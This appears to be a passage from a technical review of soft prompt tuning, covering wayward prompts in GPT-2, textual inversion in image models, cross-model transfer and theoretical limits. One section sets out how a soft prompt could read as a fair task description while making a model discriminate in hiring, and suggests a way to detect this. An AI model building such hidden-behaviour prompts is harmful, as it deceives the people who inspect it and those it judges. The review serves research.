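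In practice this seems to be rare. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found such tokens in none of the 7 language models they checked and in only 13 of the 143 translation models. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output, so results about output layers are relevant to reading its soft prompts.

The region of vectors that read as a token doesn't always contain the token's own embedding. In the earlier example with A = (1, 0) and B = (3, 3), a vector that training pulled all the way to A would read as B. A vector (x, y) reads as A only if 2x + 3y is negative, and the nearest such vector is about 0.55 away from A. This mismatch can arise when training uses one measure and reading uses another. It can't have affected many words in GPT-2, since the overlap approached 100% as γ rose. However, the overlap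 score ignores articles and punctuation, and common tokens like these may well have short embeddings, which are the easiest to misread.

The second step in the explanation is that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within one region. Khashabi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their inputs. This work makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that the responses of trained language models vary so much over such short distances.

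*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) provides a direct measurement on Qwen3-4B. The model received the instruction "Perform addition modulo 17.", some worked examples and a question. The experimenters then moved the instruction's vectors in 20 equal steps along a straight line to those of the same sentence with "subtraction" in place of "addition". They recorded how much the log-probability of the correct sum changed per unit of distance:

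| Part of the path | Change per unit of distance |
|---|---|
| First quarter, near "addition" | 3.7 |
| Middle half | 20.7 |
| Last quarter, near "subtraction" | 7.5 |

A second path, to an artificial endpoint with vectors of the same lengths as the original ones, was also about five times as sensitive in the middle as at the start. The model's output changed fairly little close to a real instruction and fastest somewhere around the border between the two words. This is weak evidence against the explanation, which requires large changes on one side of the border. But the middle half includes a stretch that is still closer to "addition", and nobody had optimized the direction of the path. Gradient descent searches for the directions in which the output changes most, so it should find larger effects over the same distance.

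*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families treat vectors between two tokens as having a meaning distinct from both.

A counting argument supports the second step more strongly. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), a single learned input vector can make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of text, or nearly 800 random tokens. Even if the random tokens were drawn from only 1,000 words, there would be about 10^2400 possible sequences. A vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand tokens, and so at most that many regions. If most of the sequences have a vector that produces them, some region must contain an enormous number of vectors with different effects. The argument doesn't show that every region is like this, or that such variety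 exists as close to the token as the penalty keeps the vectors.

### What the search procedure leaves open

The experiment shows that wayward prompts exist, but not that ordinary prompt tuning produces them, because Khashabi and colleagues had to search for them with a special penalty. Soft prompts could usually have informative readings even if someone who wanted a misleading reading could always train a soft prompt to have one.

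They also started every search at the embeddings of the target text. This doesn't appear to have improved task accuracy, since unconstrained prompts reached about the same accuracy from this start as from random common tokens. But it probably made the prompts read more like the target text. A learned vector tends to stay nearest to its starting token even without a penalty, so ordinary training would have kept some of the overlap. The penalty must have contributed too, because the overlap rose with γ. Starting from random tokens instead would test whether good prompts near the target text are easy to find from elsewhere, or only when the search begins there.

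This tendency also makes waywardness more relevant to ordinary training than the original experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts starting from random tokens, with no penalty. The prompts improved models of 7 to 20 billion parameters at math or programming while still reading mostly as those tokens. Someone who wanted a prompt to read as a particular misleading text might only need to start training from that text.

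That is the closest thing to a replication on larger language models. Others have tried the constrained version on models that handle images, but no one seems to have published a rerun on a language model larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. If the trend across GPT-2 sizes continued, the loss of accuracy would be negligible in current models. The trend is weak evidence for this because it comes from four models in one family, tested on one dataset. Still, given the results from Zhang and colleagues and from the single-vector experiments, prompts that read as unrelated text can probably steer larger models at least as well.

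Later papers sometimes confuse two different claims. To support waywardness, Kongsomjit and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues' claim that soft prompts lie in a different region from natural language. But the penalty kept the wayward prompts close to the embeddings of real tokens, and their readings were still misleading. Distance from the nearest token is therefore only one reason a reading can fail.

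### Consequences for trust and for prompt search

The most serious practical conclusion Khashabi and colleagues draw is that a soft prompt can read as harmless text and still make a model behave harmfully. They imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but its nearest tokens spell out a fair description of the task, and the company shows this text to its customers. Customers who tested the prompt on a few applications could miss the problem if none came from the affected group.

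The experiments didn't include a case like this, since all the prompts did ordinary classification. But the method doesn't depend on the task being benign. A customer with access to the vectors could run the spelled-out text as an ordinary prompt and compare its results with those of the vectors. Any difference in behavior would show that the text doesn't fully describe what the vectors do. Like the customers' first check, this one is limited to the inputs they try.

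Waywardness also explains why prompt tuning works even when training starts from irrelevant words. If good prompts exist near almost any text, the choice of starting text matters little.

The same abundance is a problem for people who want to find good written prompts by gradient descent. A natural idea is to search over vectors for the p that maximizes

(how well p does the task) × (how probable read(p) is as ordinary text).

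Khashabi and colleagues point out that this can have degenerate solutions. The first factor depends on the vectors and the second on the text, and waywardness means that the vectors and the text need not be related. The search could return a fluent sentence unrelated to the task, paired with vectors that alone make the model perform it. They expect similar trouble when someone uses gradients to find an input that makes a model give a certain answer, such as "Joe Biden". The input may produce the answer without being fluent or related to Biden. They think gradients are still useful under tight restrictions, such as allowing the search to replace "blue" only with another color.

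A continuous search can avoid ending in irrelevant text if it scores the text itself on the task instead of the vectors. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) looked for fluent natural-language prompts and found that the effective ones were related to the topic of the task and corrected the model's prior preference for some answer words over others.

More readable prompts may still perform worse. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) added interpretability terms to two existing prompt-search methods and tested them on GPT-2. Prompts that scored better on interpretability did worse on the task, and optimizing a proxy for interpretability led to odd behavior. The unrelated prompts that Batorski and colleagues found for newer models show that the best text for a task is not always about that task.

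## The same test on models that handle images

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, ran a version of the waywardness experiment on models that generate, detect and classify objects in images. They trained vectors to represent an object while keeping them close to the vector for a different word. They also moved the learned vectors into other models to see whether they still worked, which the GPT-2 experiment did not do. The method builds on textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new word.

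### Textual inversion

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has two main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model uses those vectors to turn random noise into a picture, removing a little noise at a time. Like a language model, the text encoder first looks up each token in an embedding matrix. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, added one made-up word, S*, to that matrix and trained only its vector v.

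Training needs three to five photos of the object. Each step adds random noise to a compressed version of one photo and puts the new word into a neutral sentence, such as "A photo of S*". The diffusion model then predicts the noise, and gradient descent adjusts v to minimize the average of

‖(noise added) − (noise predicted from the noisy photo and the sentence)‖².

Textual inversion is prompt tuning with a single vector inside an ordinary sentence. The model's own weights stay frozen. The vector starts at the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture", and training takes 5,000 steps, or about two hours.

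The new word also works in sentences that were not used in training, such as a request for an oil painting of S*. A word learned for a certain bowl can produce pictures of that bowl with food in it. The model has more trouble relating two learned words, and could not place two learned objects side by side. Gal and colleagues also found that vectors farther from those of real words captured the object in more detail but were much harder to combine with other instructions.

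Part of the difficulty may come from the length of the learned vectors. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that these vectors often had lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real tokens. When such a vector stands for a dog, a prompt for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. The text encoder adds a position vector to each embedding and then rescales the sum, so making a token 50 times as long cuts the position's share to roughly a fiftieth of its usual size. Each layer also adds an update of limited size, which changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The average change in direction per layer was 21 degrees with standard textual inversion and 34 degrees when Kim and colleagues fixed the length and trained only the direction.

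### Keeping the vector near an anchor

Trabucco and colleagues used three models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images, OWL-v2 draws boxes around objects that match a description, and a version of CLIP picks the description that best fits an image. They chose ten concepts from each of four datasets, ranging from "airplane" to a particular pair of pink sunglasses, with eight training images per concept.

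For each concept, the experiment used ten anchor tokens, taken from the names of the ten concepts in the same dataset. One of the ten was therefore the concept's own name or a close substitute, such as "hat" for "sombrero". Combining 40 concepts, three models, ten anchors and four limits on distance gives 4,800 learned embeddings. The listed settings give each embedding four vectors, though the constraint is written for one.

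Let a be the anchor's embedding and D the distance from a to the nearest other token. The constraint is

‖v − a‖ ≤ δ × D, with δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0.

Whenever a training step takes v outside this ball, the procedure moves it back to the edge. The penalty in the GPT-2 experiment only discouraged distance, so Khashabi and colleagues had to check afterwards what each prompt read as. Here, if δ is at most 0.5, the whole ball lies in the anchor's Voronoi cell, so the reading is known before training.

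The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Let e be any token other than the anchor. Then

D ≤ ‖e − a‖ ≤ ‖e − v‖ + ‖v − a‖.

At δ = 0.5, the last term is at most D/2, so ‖e − v‖ is at least D/2. No other token can be closer to v than the anchor is, and one can tie only if v lies exactly halfway between the two. At δ = 1.0 this is not guaranteed, because v could land on the neighboring token.

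The guarantee covers Euclidean distance but not cosine. Suppose the anchor is (2, 0) and the only other token is (6, 6), about 7.2 away. The vector (2, 3) is 3 from the anchor, which puts it inside the ball for δ = 0.5, but its direction is 56 degrees from the anchor's and only 11 degrees from the other token's. The nearest neighbors of real tokens also depend on the measure. For "apple", Kim and colleagues found "apples", "fruit" and "peach" by cosine, but an invisible control character and strings such as "heartnews" by Euclidean distance. The neighbor that sets the size of the ball may therefore be unrelated to the anchor's meaning.

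### Good vectors near unrelated words

In all three models, performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5, where the anchor is still the nearest token. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2024), reports that vectors trained without any limit did no better. A vector whose nearest token is "cat" can make Stable Diffusion draw a vase. In several cases, vectors near different anchors produced almost the same image. For example, vectors near "vase" and "candle" both produced a toy duck.

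Unrelated anchors also did about as well as the concept's own name. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, where a true description of the task gave no clear advantage, but the evidence here is broader because it covers three kinds of task.

But the score for generated images is coarse. A separate CLIP model classifies each image as one of the dataset's ten concepts, so any pair of sunglasses probably counts as the pink ones. Vectors near unrelated words could therefore miss fine details and still score well. Gal and colleagues found that vectors held close to real words captured less of the object, which suggests that this may happen.

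Trabucco and colleagues call the embedding space "fractured", and explain in the earlier version that the vectors for a given concept form a disconnected set. Their experiments show only that there are good vectors near every anchor they tried. These vectors could all belong to one connected region that passes close to many words. Testing whether the set is disconnected would require looking for paths between the vectors along which performance stays high.

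### From strawberry to sombrero

Trabucco and colleagues trained a vector near the one for "strawberry" to make Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero. To see how a vector near one word can produce another object, they generated images using only the first few of the text encoder's 24 layers. These images showed strawberries, and sombreros appeared only when they used nearly all the layers.

Trabucco and colleagues also plotted the encoder's internal states for many concepts and anchors. The states grouped by anchor at layers 1, 8 and 16, but by layer 24 they grouped by the concept the vectors were trained to produce. The same pattern appeared in the other models. The researchers conclude that the learned vectors "target the final layers".

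The constraint makes the early part of this pattern unsurprising. A vector close to "strawberry" gives the first layer almost the same input as the word does, and the difference takes more layers to grow. Training adjusts the vector to improve the final output, not to change any particular layer's output. Two-dimensional plots of this kind can also make groups look more separate than they are.

In the final layer, vectors that started near ten unrelated words ended up in similar states if they had been trained for the same concept. This suggests that the late layers have something like a common state for a sombrero, which many different inputs can reach. Comparing that state with the one produced by the ordinary word "sombrero" would help show whether the learned vectors use the model's existing concept or produce the same picture in another way.

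### Moving a vector to another model

Two models may store the same words in different coordinates, so a vector from one usually has to be converted before the other can use it. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map T for each ordered pair of models. If y(w) is the embedding of word w in the first model and x(w) its embedding in the second, T minimizes the average of

‖x(w) − T y(w)‖²

over more than 40,000 words that both models have. They left the anchor words out of the fit and used them as a test. These ordinary words worked nearly as well after conversion as the second model's own embeddings did, with a small loss in detection.

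Most learned vectors stopped working after conversion. Because T is linear, it converts the anchor a and the learned change p separately: T(a + p) = T a + T p. T a lands close to the same anchor word in the new model. If T p has no effect on the new model, only the anchor's meaning is left. This fits a remark in the earlier version of the paper that converted vectors "snap to the nearest word" and lose what training added.

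Transfer was usually poor when δ was below 1, but it sometimes worked much better with no limit on distance. For each pair of tasks, the table gives the best result among the four datasets, as a share of the result from vectors trained directly for the second task.

| Trained for | Used for | Best share of direct performance (%) | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Generation | 84 | PASCAL VOC |
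| Generation | Classification | 59 | COCO |
| Detection | Generation | 30 | PASCAL VOC |
| Classification | Detection | 28 | ImageNet |
| Generation | Detection | 28 | ImageNet |
| Detection | Classification | 26 | COCO |

The learned changes must have carried much of the concept into the new model. Only one anchor in ten was the concept's own name, so if the transferred vectors had simply turned back into their anchors, about one trial in ten should have produced the right object, far below the observed 84%. The PASCAL concepts are common things such as cats, cars and airplanes. On the DreamBooth dataset, which contains particular objects, the images Stable Diffusion made from vectors trained for classification lacked the fine details.

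### Adversarial perturbations or new words

Trabucco and colleagues conclude that the learned vectors are closer to adversarial perturbations than to words. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to produce a large change in a model's output. They point out that a small change to almost any word's vector can have this effect, and that the same change usually fails in other models, even though ordinary words work across models.

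They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number to the anchor words, and the noisy versions transferred about as well as the words themselves. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, where embeddings have 1,024 numbers, such noise has a length of about 0.32. If its tokens have lengths near 0.4, as in Kim and colleagues' measurements, two tokens at right angles are 0.57 apart. The nearest neighbor is probably no farther than that, so a learned change at δ = 0.5 would be at most about 0.28 long. A learned change turned "strawberry" into a sombrero, but random changes at least as large still produced a strawberry. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, which is typical of adversarial perturbations.

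The noise test doesn't show that the failure to transfer is adversarial, though. Noise leaves the word's meaning unchanged, so the map only has to transfer the word. When a learned change adds a new meaning, the map has to transfer that too, and it may do so unreliably because it was fitted only to words. If real words hardly differ along p's direction, the fit contains little information about where p should go. Trabucco and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the linear map, and it did slightly worse, but they fitted it to the same words, so it probably had the same weakness.

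Some adversarial prompts transfer between language models, so a failure to transfer isn't a reliable sign that an input is adversarial. The vectors from textual inversion also behave like words in one respect, since they combine with other words in new sentences. Trabucco and colleagues scored whether the right concept appeared, so their results don't show whether a sombrero vector near "strawberry" can also be combined in this way.

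### Transfer between language models

Copying a soft prompt from one language model to another without converting it mostly fails. In *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, Wu, Wu and Mou (2023) trained prompts that get BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, to complete facts such as where Dante was born. Copied prompts scored between 0.1 and 6.3%, while prompts trained on the receiving model scored 41 to 52%. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) also reports very poor transfer, except between a model and a smaller one distilled from it. The smaller model's embeddings started as copies of the larger one's, so the two probably shared much of their coordinate system.

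The more recent *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* copied prompts from Qwen3-VL-8B into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raising the average detection score from 9.9 without a prompt to 10.7. The same prompts scored 14.7 on the original model. The copied prompts helped on 13 of 20 datasets and hurt on 7, by about 3 points on average in each case. A fair coin would come up heads at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence of transfer. The copied prompts also beat written descriptions of the same prompts on 18 datasets, but the descriptions averaged 9.3, less than the new model scored without any prompt.

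When a network converts prompts from one model to another, the result depends on how that network is trained. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a small network to convert prompts from RoBERTa for the much larger T5-XXL. They trained one version to bring each converted prompt close to a prompt trained on T5 for the same task, and another to make T5 do the task well, wherever the converted vectors ended up. Both versions in the table were trained on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

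| Task | Random prompt (%) | Map trained on distance (%) | Map trained on behavior (%) | Prompt trained on T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (used to train the map) | 31.8 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| SNLI (similar task) | 31.9 | 32.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 |
| QNLI (similar task) | 49.3 | 49.0 | 82.7 | 95.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49.0 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 97.4 |

The map trained on distance was useless for new tasks, while the one trained on behavior worked for similar tasks. Trabucco and colleagues also fitted their maps by distance, so the maps may have caused some of their failures.

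However, the behavior-trained map may not have preserved much information from the original prompts. Su and colleagues found that a prompt for one task often works for similar tasks on the same model. A map that turned every input into roughly the same inference prompt would therefore give much the same results. Feeding the trained map random vectors instead of prompts would test this.

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by using no task data from the receiving model. They described each learned vector by its cosines with 8,192 tokens that both models share, then searched the second model for a vector with a similar pattern of cosines. They report that this worked much better than trained maps. If so, a learned vector's position relative to ordinary words can determine part of what it does. Wu and colleagues' prompts started from random numbers and could move anywhere, whereas Trabucco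 and colleagues kept most of theirs close to an unrelated word. That constraint may favor solutions that work in only one model.

Many researchers now assume poor transfer. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, assume without testing that their method for putting soft prompts into words wouldn't work on prompts from another model.

Even prompts made of ordinary words often don't help models other than the one they were optimized for. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took written prompts optimized for each of 11 models on a set of inference questions and gave them to the other models. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. Every model can read these prompts without conversion, so they probably failed to transfer because they corrected mistakes particular to one model. A soft prompt could fail to transfer for the same reason, even if its vectors were as meaningful as words.

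A transfer test therefore measures whether a vector, a map and a second model work together, but it can't show whether the vector draws on a concept the first model has. A more direct test of the adversarial reading could train the map on the second model's behavior, using learned vectors for some concepts, and then try it on vectors for the remaining concepts. If those vectors still failed while ordinary words and random inputs behaved as expected, the map would be a less likely cause of the failure.

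## Theory and small models: what free vectors can do that tokens cannot

When a learned vector works in a large model, it is hard to tell how much the vector contributed and how much the model could already do. This is easier to tell in small models trained on simple data, because the best possible prediction and the best possible hard prompt are both known. Mathematical results about transformers address the same question by describing what any prompt could make a frozen network do.

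### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Suppose the training sequences come from many tasks, and task τ occurs with probability P(τ). The predictor with the lowest average loss is then a Bayesian one. It starts with the belief P(τ) in each task and, after a prompt s, updates it to

P(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) × P(τ).

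The predictor with the minimum loss averages the tasks' own predictions for the next token, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that task. A network trained close to this minimum should behave in nearly the same way, without changing its parameters as it processes the input. A prompt steers such a network by shifting these probabilities before the real input begins.

On this account, a good hard prompt always exists for any single task in the training data, because a long enough typical sample of the task will concentrate the model's beliefs on it. There may be no good hard prompt for a task that requires behavior unlike anything in training, or for a mixture of several tasks, since more evidence usually narrows the beliefs to a single task.

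### Six tosses of a coin

Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin tosses. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 tosses, each from a new coin whose bias was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The vocabulary had two tokens, heads and tails. The ideal predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after n tosses with h heads.

The target was a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. The best prompt of six tokens contains one head, which gives 2/8 = 0.25. The expected extra loss on the next toss is

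0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.75) ≈ 0.007 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss for natural logarithms. Six tails would give 1/8 = 0.125, at a cost of 0.022 nats.

The extra loss on one toss is tiny, but Laplace's rule keeps updating the prediction. If the next toss is a head, the prediction rises to 3/9 = 0.33, although the coin hasn't changed. Over 50 tosses, the expected extra loss adds up to about 0.57 nats, compared with 1.48 without a prompt. A prompt of three tails gives a prediction of exactly 0.2 on the first toss, but its expected extra loss over all 50 is higher, at 0.80 nats, because it provides less evidence and later tosses move the prediction more.

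A search through every six-token string found none that made the trained networks predict optimally. A soft prompt of six vectors did, both in a transformer with one attention layer and in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a fixed-size memory. The predictions stayed close to optimal for 200 tosses, even though the prompts were trained on only 50.

To achieve this, the soft prompt has to fix the network's estimate at 0.2 as firmly as far more than six tosses would. The ideal predictor would need a hard prompt of about 98 tokens, 19 of them heads, to bring the extra loss over 50 tosses down to 0.04 nats. Tokens could therefore produce the same prediction in principle, but they would need far more positions than the free vectors did.

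Genewein and colleagues also tried two intermediate methods. One let each prompt position be a blend of heads and tails, and the other let it be any pair of numbers in place of the token's code. Neither reached the optimum. The network maps those two numbers linearly to a 128-dimensional vector, so both methods are confined to a plane, and only the full soft prompt could leave it. Language models, by contrast, have many more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of their token embeddings can probably reach every direction. This difference, which Genewein and colleagues also mention, is a reason not to expect the same ranking of methods in large models.

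### Two coins, and a network without training

The second target was a mixture in which each sequence was equally likely to come from a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads or one with a 0.8 probability. After ten heads and five tails, the ideal predictor for this mixture assigns almost all the probability to the 0.8 coin, so it gives the next flip a 0.80 chance of heads. Laplace's rule gives 11/17, or 0.65.

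No sequence of tosses can turn Laplace's rule into the ideal predictor for a mixture of two coins. After h heads and t tails, the probability it assigns to a bias θ is proportional to θ^h × (1 − θ)^t, which has a single peak, while the distribution for the mixture must have two.

This proof doesn't cover soft prompts, since a free vector isn't a coin toss. But no soft prompt reached the optimum either. The best ones improved the predictions, but lengthening the prompt from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Training all the weights worked, and in the transformer so did LoRA, which adds small corrections to the weight matrices. Gradient descent may have missed a better soft prompt, but the same training budget had been enough for the single coin.

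The limit depends on what the model was trained on. Genewein and colleagues show that if some training sequences open with a description of a mixture and then follow it, a prompt can select any mixture described this way. Ordinary text contains such descriptions, so a language model might respond correctly to a sentence about two coins even though no list of tosses would have the same effect.

Surprisingly, six learned vectors made an untrained transformer with random weights predict coin tosses fairly well, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias. It came close to the ideal predictor but didn't match it, and its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 tosses used to train the vectors. Hard prompts were ineffective, and soft prompts did very little for an untrained LSTM. *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* likewise reports that soft prompts can make randomly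 initialized transformers memorize finite datasets.

The prompt can't have produced these results by eliciting learned knowledge, because the network had learned nothing. The ability must have come from the architecture, the random weights and the 768 numbers in the prompt.

### What a prompt changes in one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit from the way attention works. In an attention layer, each position i compares itself with every position j that it can see and gives it a score s_ij. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

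A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum of exp(s_ir) over all visible positions r),

and its output t_i is the average of the positions' value vectors v_j with these weights.

Now put one learned vector p in front of the text:

1. The scores between text positions stay the same, so every numerator exp(s_ij) does too. The denominator gains one term, for p.
2. If α_i is the share of attention that position i now gives to p, each weight on the text shrinks from A_ij to (1 − α_i) × A_ij.
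3. The new output is therefore t_i′ = α_i × v_p + (1 − α_i) × t_i.

The prompt scales down the original output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector, v_p. It can't change the ratio of attention between words in the text. If a position gave weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two words and the prompt takes half its attention, the weights become 0.375 and 0.125, which is still three to one. With several learned vectors, v_p becomes a weighted average of their values. This average can vary with the position i, but Petrov and colleagues found that the weights over the prompt hardly changed from one input to another.

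That derivation is for prefix-tuning, but *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a soft prompt acts in exactly the same way at the first layer. It also proves that every prompt, even one meant to do nothing, changes an attention head's output on at least one input.

The formula rules out some simple tasks for a single attention layer. Suppose two texts end in the same token at the same position, with outputs t₁ and t₂ there. The last token gives the learned vectors the same scores in both texts, so the prompt pulls both outputs toward the same point b. The prompt can't swap the outputs, because t₂ would have to lie between t₁ and b while t₁ lay between t₂ and b. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also uses inputs that share a token to construct small datasets that a given transformer can't memorize with any soft prompt.

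The formula also suggests how soft prompts succeeded with coins. A prompt that takes nearly all the attention makes the layer's output almost constant, which suits a fixed prediction of 0.2. For coins of every bias, suppose that an untrained layer spreads its attention about evenly over n tosses and that the prompt counts as much as w tosses. The output is then

(w × b + sum of the tosses' values) / (w + n).

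Laplace's rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), has the same form, with two imaginary tosses in place of the prompt. So random attention may do most of the counting, while the prompt adjusts the result so that the frozen output layer turns it into sensible probabilities. An LSTM has no such averaging step, which could be why soft prompts helped it so little.

### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested their limit on small transformers that read ten digits and had to output a transformed version. They used prefix-tuning, which is at least as expressive as a soft prompt. The first model, with one layer and one attention head, had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a prefix of length one instead, it scored 0%. The trained model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't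 reverse this.

A second model, with four heads, had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of length one raised accuracy on the target task to 90–98%.

The third model had 40 layers and the same four tasks, and the prefixes had length 12:

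| Task for the prefix | Relation to training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four training tasks | Already learned | 100 |
| Sort up, then add one | Combines two learned tasks | 93 |
| Replace each digit by how often it occurs | Requires counting | 1 |

In a four-layer model with the same training, a LoRA correction reached 92% on the counting task, while a length-12 prefix with as many trainable parameters scored 0%. So neither the difficulty of the task itself nor the number of trainable parameters can explain the prefix's failure.

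These experiments support the view that prompts select and combine existing skills, but they don't prove that prompts can do nothing else. The attention formula covers one layer at a time. A prompt shifts the first layer's outputs, which are the second layer's inputs, so it can change how the second layer divides its attention. Petrov and colleagues show that in a model with only attention layers, the prompt can add terms that each depend on one text position and rescale the original interaction between pairs of positions, but it can't otherwise change that interaction, as fine-tuning can. A real transformer also has nonlinear layers between its attention layers, which make a prompt's effect harder to bound.

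The paper's wording also became more cautious. In the October 2023 version, Petrov and colleagues wrote that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". The published version says they may not be able to.

### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

Months later, the same three researchers proved a result that seems to contradict the first. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) constructed a single attention head with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. Each learned vector stores a point on the sphere and the function's value there. An input attends mostly to the stored points nearest to it, so the output is close to a weighted average of their values. With more vectors, the stored points can be closer together, which makes the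 approximation more accurate. For functions on sequences of T inputs, T + 2 attention layers are enough, however small the allowed error.

Petrov (2025) explains in *Universal In-context Approximation* that both results can hold because the second relies on how the text attends to the prompt and doesn't need the text to attend differently to itself. In the formula above, the head is built so that α_i is close to 1 and the average over the prompt's values changes with the input. The trained prefixes in the earlier experiments barely used this input-dependent average.

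The proven upper bound on the number of vectors grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the allowed error and m is the dimension of the sphere. The theorem requires m to be at least 8. At m = 8 the bound grows as ε^−378, so halving the error multiplies it by 2^378, or about 10^114. Far fewer vectors may be enough in practice.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved universality for an even simpler design, with one layer and one head. Their proof covers sequence-to-sequence functions whose outputs change at a limited rate. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculated that at the size of BERT-base, a small older model, that construction would need a prompt with more than 10^(10^640) numbers to store two pairs of short inputs and outputs.

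Universality in this sense isn't special to free vectors either. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt of ordinary tokens. Petrov and colleagues note that in their own construction, a string of tokens could encode each learned vector to any desired precision. As with the coin, tokens and free vectors differ in how long the prompt has to be.

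All these proofs use model weights chosen to suit the argument. Petrov and colleagues think their construction for sequences is highly unlikely to arise in a transformer trained on real data.

### A skill stored entirely in the prompt

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They proved that a single attention layer with random weights can, with probability 1, approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given a suitable soft prompt.

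Their method starts from n examples, each with an input x_i and a value y_i, and turns each example into one vector p_i. The vector has to satisfy a small set of linear equations. Most of them fix its attention score for every possible input x, so that after normalization the weight on p_i is proportional to

exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²),

where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. One more equation makes the value that p_i contributes equal to y_i. There are only two more equations than the input has dimensions, and the vector has more numbers than that, so with random weights a solution almost surely exists. The layer then returns a weighted average of the stored values, in which nearby examples count most. A constant added to the scores makes the input's attention to itself negligible.

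This shows how free vectors can do things that a short string of tokens can't. The prompt contains the examples, and the random network only compares and averages. A token's embedding would satisfy the equations only by chance.

The prompt again has to be long. With n vectors, the squared error falls as n^(−2/(2 + k)), apart from logarithmic factors, for smoothly varying functions whose inputs have k underlying dimensions. Halving this error takes 4 times as many vectors when k is 2, and about 2,000 times as many when k is 20. The vectors also have to grow as the approximation gets finer.

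### How much a prompt can hold

Meyer and colleagues show that if the prompt's vectors can't exceed a certain magnitude, the number of input-output pairs that any given transformer, trained or not, can reliably memorize grows at most in proportion to the number of vectors. That number of pairs also has a ceiling, however long the prompt is.

Small changes to bounded vectors produce only small changes in the output. If outputs that differ by less than some tolerance count as the same, a prompt of a given length can produce only finitely many distinct results. That number grows exponentially with prompt length. The number of possible answers to k questions also grows exponentially with k, so k can grow only linearly with prompt length. The ceiling exists because attention averages over the prompt, so extra vectors hardly change the average once the prompt is very long.

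*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* proves that a transformer of constant size can memorize n pairs with a prompt of length about √(nN), where N is the sequence length. This length grows more slowly than the linear rule because the construction uses more precise numbers as n grows, which the fixed tolerance in the other theorem rules out. The extra precision is necessary because storing n unrelated answers takes at least n bits, so each vector must hold, on average, at least about √(n/N) bits.

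Trained models can also fit a lot of information into one vector. In their first paper, Petrov and colleagues found that the 32,000 single tokens of LLaMA-7B led to 24,426 different completions, while a partial search over one free vector found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens. The experiments in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* fit much more into one vector. The earlier, cautious estimate of 10^2400 random sequences corresponds to about 8,000 bits in one Llama-3.1-8B vector, or about 2 bits for each of its 4,096 numbers. An ordinary token, chosen from about 128,000, carries at most 17 bits.

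Reproducing one stored text is different from performing a task on inputs that the prompt has never encountered, though. The results fit together once we separate what each one assumes:

| Result | Model | Depth | Vectors in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt can't redivide attention within the text (Petrov and colleagues) | Any | One layer at a time | Any |
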